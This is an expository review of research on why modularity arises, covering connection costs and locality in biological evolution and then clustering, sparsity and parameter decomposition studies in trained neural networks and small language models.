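The review expresses doubt that connection costs are the main cause of modularity in nature. These costs clearly matter in brains, but modules occur throughout biology, and it isn't obvious that a similar cost applies to signalling molecules in bacteria.

Clune and colleagues had hypothesised that connections might have costs inside cells. Extra steps in a signalling pathway might delay an important response. A gene has limited room nearby for the proteins that control it, and a protein has limited surface for others to attach to. Their strongest evidence, however, came from blood vessels and nervous systems. The 2018 study offers a different explanation for sparse gene networks, that random mutations destroy connections more easily than they create them. But in the retina simulations, a strong bias towards destroying connections had no such effect.

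The team found a related idea, locality, more convincing. Cells mostly affect their neighbours, through chemicals or physical contact, so cells that need to interact a lot have to form a small, compact group. This fits the fact that organs occupy separate regions of the body. Locality might also explain why people can recognise biological modules, since modules scattered through the body would be much harder to see. A reader of the review added that in a developing brain, long-range connections are difficult to place and nearly impossible to rewire later, while local circuits can still change. The team planned to test locality by giving artificial neurons positions in space and penalising longer connections more heavily.

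In the earlier retina experiments, modules appeared even when the cost depended only on the number of connections, and also when the experimenters shuffled the positions of the inputs so that left and right were no longer separate in space. Distance is therefore not necessary for modularity, at least in small networks, though it may still explain why a module's parts are close together.

The review also cites Jacobs and Jordan's *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992), which studied networks that learn but do not evolve. The review says these networks had a built-in bias towards short connections and no explicit penalty. Clune and colleagues describe the learning method as minimising connection length as well as improving performance, which sounds more like a penalty. The method produced more modularity, but a later researcher could not reproduce this with other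 learning methods.

### Explanations the review left out

All the explanations in the review depend on selection. Modules might also arise from the way mutations change a network, as in the body-plan simulation where networks became more modular through mutation alone.

Gene duplication could produce modules. A copied gene starts with the same partners as the original, so repeated copying could build up groups of genes with similar connections. Clune and colleagues call this plausible, but they kept the number of nodes fixed in their own simulations. The gene-network studies of 2010 and 2018 also left duplication out, so none of these experiments can show how much it contributes.

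Another possibility is that mutations multiply the strength of a connection instead of adding to it. Halving or doubling a strength of 0.01 leaves it close to zero, but adding or subtracting 0.5 makes the connection strong. Under multiplication, weak connections would tend to stay weak, and a network could become sparse without any penalty on its wiring. The 2018 study suggests that this would not be enough to produce modules, but it could strengthen selection that already favoured them. The retina simulations changed connection strengths in fixed steps, and the gene-network simulations added, removed or replaced connections, so neither tested multiplicative mutations.

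## Modularity in trained neural networks

In April 2022 McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq believed that networks trained by gradient descent were already somewhat modular, even though nobody had changed their goals during training or penalised their connections. They wondered whether this was because the design of modern networks acts like a connection cost, because training on small random batches of data resembles a changing goal, or because a network with enough parameters can only work if it divides into parts. All three explanations depend on the modularity being real, and the evidence for that came from Daniel Filan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley.

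### Clusters in the weights

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of this work, studied small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The researchers turned each network into a graph, with neurons as nodes and the size of each weight as the strength of a connection. The 2022 team thought the researchers had measured modularity with the Q-score, but one of the researchers corrected this in a comment, saying they had used the normalised cut. This measure takes the share of each module's neurons' total connection strength that leads out of the module, and adds up the shares. A low total means the network is modular.

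The researchers trained ten networks on each of three sets of images. They pruned each network, removing weak connections until 90% were gone, and had a computer search for a good way to divide it into four modules. They then compared each network with 320 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more modular than all their shuffled copies, as were seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits. Of the ten trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, only one was more modular than all its copies, and five were less modular than all theirs.

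Even where the effect was reliable, it was small. The clothing networks had an average normalised cut of 1.88, compared with 1.99 for their shuffled copies. Averaged over the four modules, about 47% of a module's connection strength led out of it, compared with about 50% in the shuffled copies. The researchers called the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

These networks had also been under some pressure to be modular, because the researchers pruned them with the connection-cost hypothesis in mind. In one check, they trained networks to memorise arbitrary labels for 3,000 images of random noise. These networks were no more modular than untrained ones before pruning, but all of them were more modular than their shuffled copies afterwards. Pruning had no such effect on networks given more random images than they could memorise, so the modularity seems to have needed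 both learning and pruning.

The group later also studied unpruned networks and larger image classifiers. Filan (2024) reports in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that trained networks are typically more clustered than untrained ones, and often more clustered than random networks with the same distribution of weights. But the result may depend on the measure. The team reported in a footnote to a June 2022 post that, according to Filan, the group had repeated its experiments with a different measure and found no modularity beyond chance. The team had also found in its own work that two measures could disagree about whether a network was modular at all.

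Clusters in the weights are useful for interpretability only if they do different jobs. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested this by disabling one cluster at a time and measuring how much worse the network performed. It compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unusually important groups were more common among the clusters, but the average cluster was not always more important than the average random group. The neurons in a cluster were also more likely to respond to the same features of an image, though not to the same class label. So the clusters are somewhat related to function, but many may have no clear job.

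### A small test of changing goals

The June 2022 post listed ten experiments the team wanted people to run, and a reader tried the one with pairs of handwritten digits. The reader placed two digits side by side in one image and trained some networks to output their sum. Other networks were trained to output a weighted sum, with each digit multiplied by a random nonzero whole number between −8 and 8. These multipliers changed after every ten passes through the data. Both were set to 1 for the last ten of the hundred passes, so these networks finished on the same task as the first group.

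With nine random draws from 256 possible pairs of numbers, a goal would rarely repeat, so the test was closer to the team's own variant, randomly sampled modularly varying goals (RMVG), than to the 2005 experiments.

If a network has a separate part for each digit, replacing one digit should leave the other part's activations (the outputs of its neurons) unchanged. The reader measured the change as

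|v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

where v and w are the lists of all the network's activations before and after the replacement, and |v| is the length of v as a vector. The average was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs each. The results varied by about 0.02 and 0.05 respectively.

The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence for modularity. There were few runs, and the average excludes one or two networks with varying goals that failed to learn anything. More importantly, the measure ignores which neurons changed. The score would fall if the network had separate parts, but it would also fall if every neuron responded a little less to both digits. The reader also had no score for a network known to be modular, so it is hard to judge how far 0.55 is from a modular result. The reader was dissatisfied with the measure too, and said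 the lack of a good one had been the main obstacle.

### Measuring information instead of weights

The team had already explained why the Q-score is only a rough guide to the information that parts exchange. Two strong connections can carry signals that always cancel each other out. A neuron may have large weights but never activate, so its connections carry nothing. The graph also leaves out each neuron's bias, a number added to its input that can affect whether it activates. The normalised cut has the same faults.

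Mutual information, the number of bits that one part's activity reveals about another's, also fails as a measure because parts can share information without communicating. Suppose a network uses two completely separate parts to count the ducks and the shadows in a picture. Ducks cast shadows, so pictures with many ducks tend to have many shadows, and the two parts will have high mutual information even though neither affects the other.

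Subtracting the information both parts could have gotten from the input doesn't help. The input determines everything inside an ordinary network, so the subtraction would leave nothing even when one part depends on another's computation. The team compared this to a person who is given a large number and waits for a colleague to find its prime factors. In principle the number already determines the factors, but the person still learns something when the colleague announces them.

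The team's solution was to intervene. A researcher first runs the network normally and records how often part B takes each of its values. The researcher then runs it again while setting B to values drawn with the same frequencies but unrelated to the input, and records how part C responds. The information that B sends to C is

I = the sum, over all b and c, of P(b) × P(c | do(B = b)) × log₂[P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c)]

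Here "do(B = b)" means that the researcher has forced B to take the value b.

A coin toss shows how this differs from ordinary mutual information. Suppose the input is a fair coin toss and both B and C output the result. Their mutual information is one bit whether C reads the coin directly or copies B. If C reads the coin directly, forcing B to output "heads" has no effect on C, and the new measure gives zero. If C copies B, C will also output "heads", and the measure gives one bit. In the duck example, forcing the duck count to change would not affect the shadow count, so the measure would correctly treat the two parts as separate.

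To turn this into a modularity score, the team suggested dividing a network into the two parts that exchange the least information. The score would be the average exchange over all possible divisions, divided by this minimum. They would need to correct for size, since a part with only a few neurons can't send much information. They would also have to sample divisions, because a large network has too many to check. When they published the idea, they had tried it only on a simple thought experiment, and they weren't sure how to apply it to parts that span several layers and send information both ways.

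The choice of measure strongly affects which modules are found, as Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) showed in the same month in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained more than 300 small networks on handwritten digits and used eight measures of whether two neurons have similar functions. Four were based on how the neurons respond to inputs, and four on how they affect the network's output or its error. For each measure, the researchers grouped the neurons to get the highest Q-score. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but the two kinds produced very different ones. Anyone looking for modules in such a network therefore has to choose first which kind of similarity to use.

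Lange and colleagues also found that a network can have a high modularity score without having modules in the ordinary sense. Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. Both they and Filan's group found that dropout made networks more modular, though they had expected the opposite. Lange and colleagues think this happens because dropout produces groups of nearly identical neurons, perhaps so that a spare is available when one is switched off. Such neurons are easy to group together, but the groups need not divide the task into subtasks.

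The team came to doubt that modules should consist of neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so dividing a network into groups of neurons may not separate its computations. They considered defining modules by combinations of activations instead, so that one neuron could contribute to more than one module.

### Broad minima

The team also conjectured that gradient descent might find modular solutions even with a fixed goal and no penalty on connections, because these solutions might have broader minima. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. A minimum is broad if the parameters can change somewhat without raising the loss much. Gradient descent is probably more likely to end up in a broad minimum than a narrow one, because a broad one takes up more of the parameter space. The team said that its early experiments with small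 networks on the retina task agreed with the conjecture, and asked others to repeat them.

Their mathematics concerned a related question, which is what makes a minimum broad. Suppose that a network with a single output f fits its training data perfectly, and that the loss is the sum of its squared errors. If each parameter θⱼ changes by a small amount δⱼ, the loss rises by approximately

the sum, over all training examples, of (Σⱼ δⱼ × ∂f/∂θⱼ)²

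The part in brackets is the change in the output. Some changes to the parameters have no effect on the output, and these make the minimum broader. For example, if f = θ₁x + θ₂x, raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves f unchanged. If f = θ₁x + θ₂cos(x), the two changes can't cancel, because the parameters control different features of the input. The team concluded that a minimum is broader when the network has fewer independent features, or when those features are smaller.

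This calculation doesn't establish the conjecture about modularity, because a network with two separate modules might have more independent features than a tangled one. A commenter pointed out that the calculation doesn't carry over directly to networks with several outputs and other kinds of loss. The examples were also unusually convenient because their output was a weighted sum of features. In a deep network, it is much less clear what counts as a feature.

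### Networks trained to be sparse

The later experiments closest to the connection-cost hypothesis come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This method set a fixed limit on the number of connections, whereas Clune, Mouret and Lipson had used a cost that evolution could trade against performance. The limit also ignored distance, so the experiments do not test the team's idea about locality.

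Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could do it with everything else disabled by being fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not easily do the task without it.

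The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and a later component copies this information to the place where the quoted text has to end. A person can follow every step. Another circuit counts nested brackets, and the researchers noticed that it takes an average over the whole text. They predicted that a long list would cause errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

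A small circuit isn't necessarily a module. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used only 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes, so these components lack the kind of isolation that raises a Q-score. The experiment shows that limiting connections makes individual computations much smaller and easier to follow, but not that the whole network divides into separate parts.

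Making a model of a given size sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, so they have begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, so that researchers can study the sparse copy instead.

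Sparsity seems to help even at the level of single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares sparse models with ordinary ones and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually in the sparse models but not in the ordinary ones.

Separating the parts of a network does not guarantee that they will specialise. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a training penalty that discourages groups of neurons from interfering with one another. The penalty worked, and it reduced how much of the network a researcher has to search to explain a behaviour. But when the researchers used automated tools to look for the groups' functions, they found no obvious specialisation. Lange and colleagues cite a similar 2021 result by Béna and Goodman, in which modules with extremely few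 connections between them still did not always handle separate information. These results support the commenter on the 2022 review who insisted that modularity and specialisation need different explanations.

### Finding parts in an ordinary network

Bushnaq has since worked on a different approach, which leaves the trained network as it is and looks for parts in its parameters. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It writes the full list of a network's parameters as a sum of several lists, called components. The components should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A component can include parts of many neurons, so this approach doesn't assume that modules are groups of neurons.

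Each component in this version was as large as the whole network, which made the method impractical for all but tiny examples. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needs less computation. It builds components from smaller pieces, each of which responds to one pattern of activity and produces another. In a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights, each piece can be described with 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

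Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further version of the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The main change was a stricter test of whether a piece is unnecessary for a given input. The earlier method removed random combinations of the supposedly unnecessary pieces and checked that the output stayed the same. The new one searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most, because random trials could miss pieces that might be harmless to remove separately but not together.

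Many of the resulting pieces had recognisable roles. Some worked together across several attention heads, the units that move information between words, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned to edit the model by hand, changing how it predicts words about emotions. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it tests whether they can use their account of the parameters to predict an edit's effect.

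The results do not settle whether ordinary training produces modularity in the sense of the 2022 review. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different parts for different inputs, and say that it could not be decomposed otherwise. Their method looks for the parts that best fit this description. But a part that the network uses only occasionally may still interact with many others whenever it is active, so a network could have recognisable parts without being very modular.
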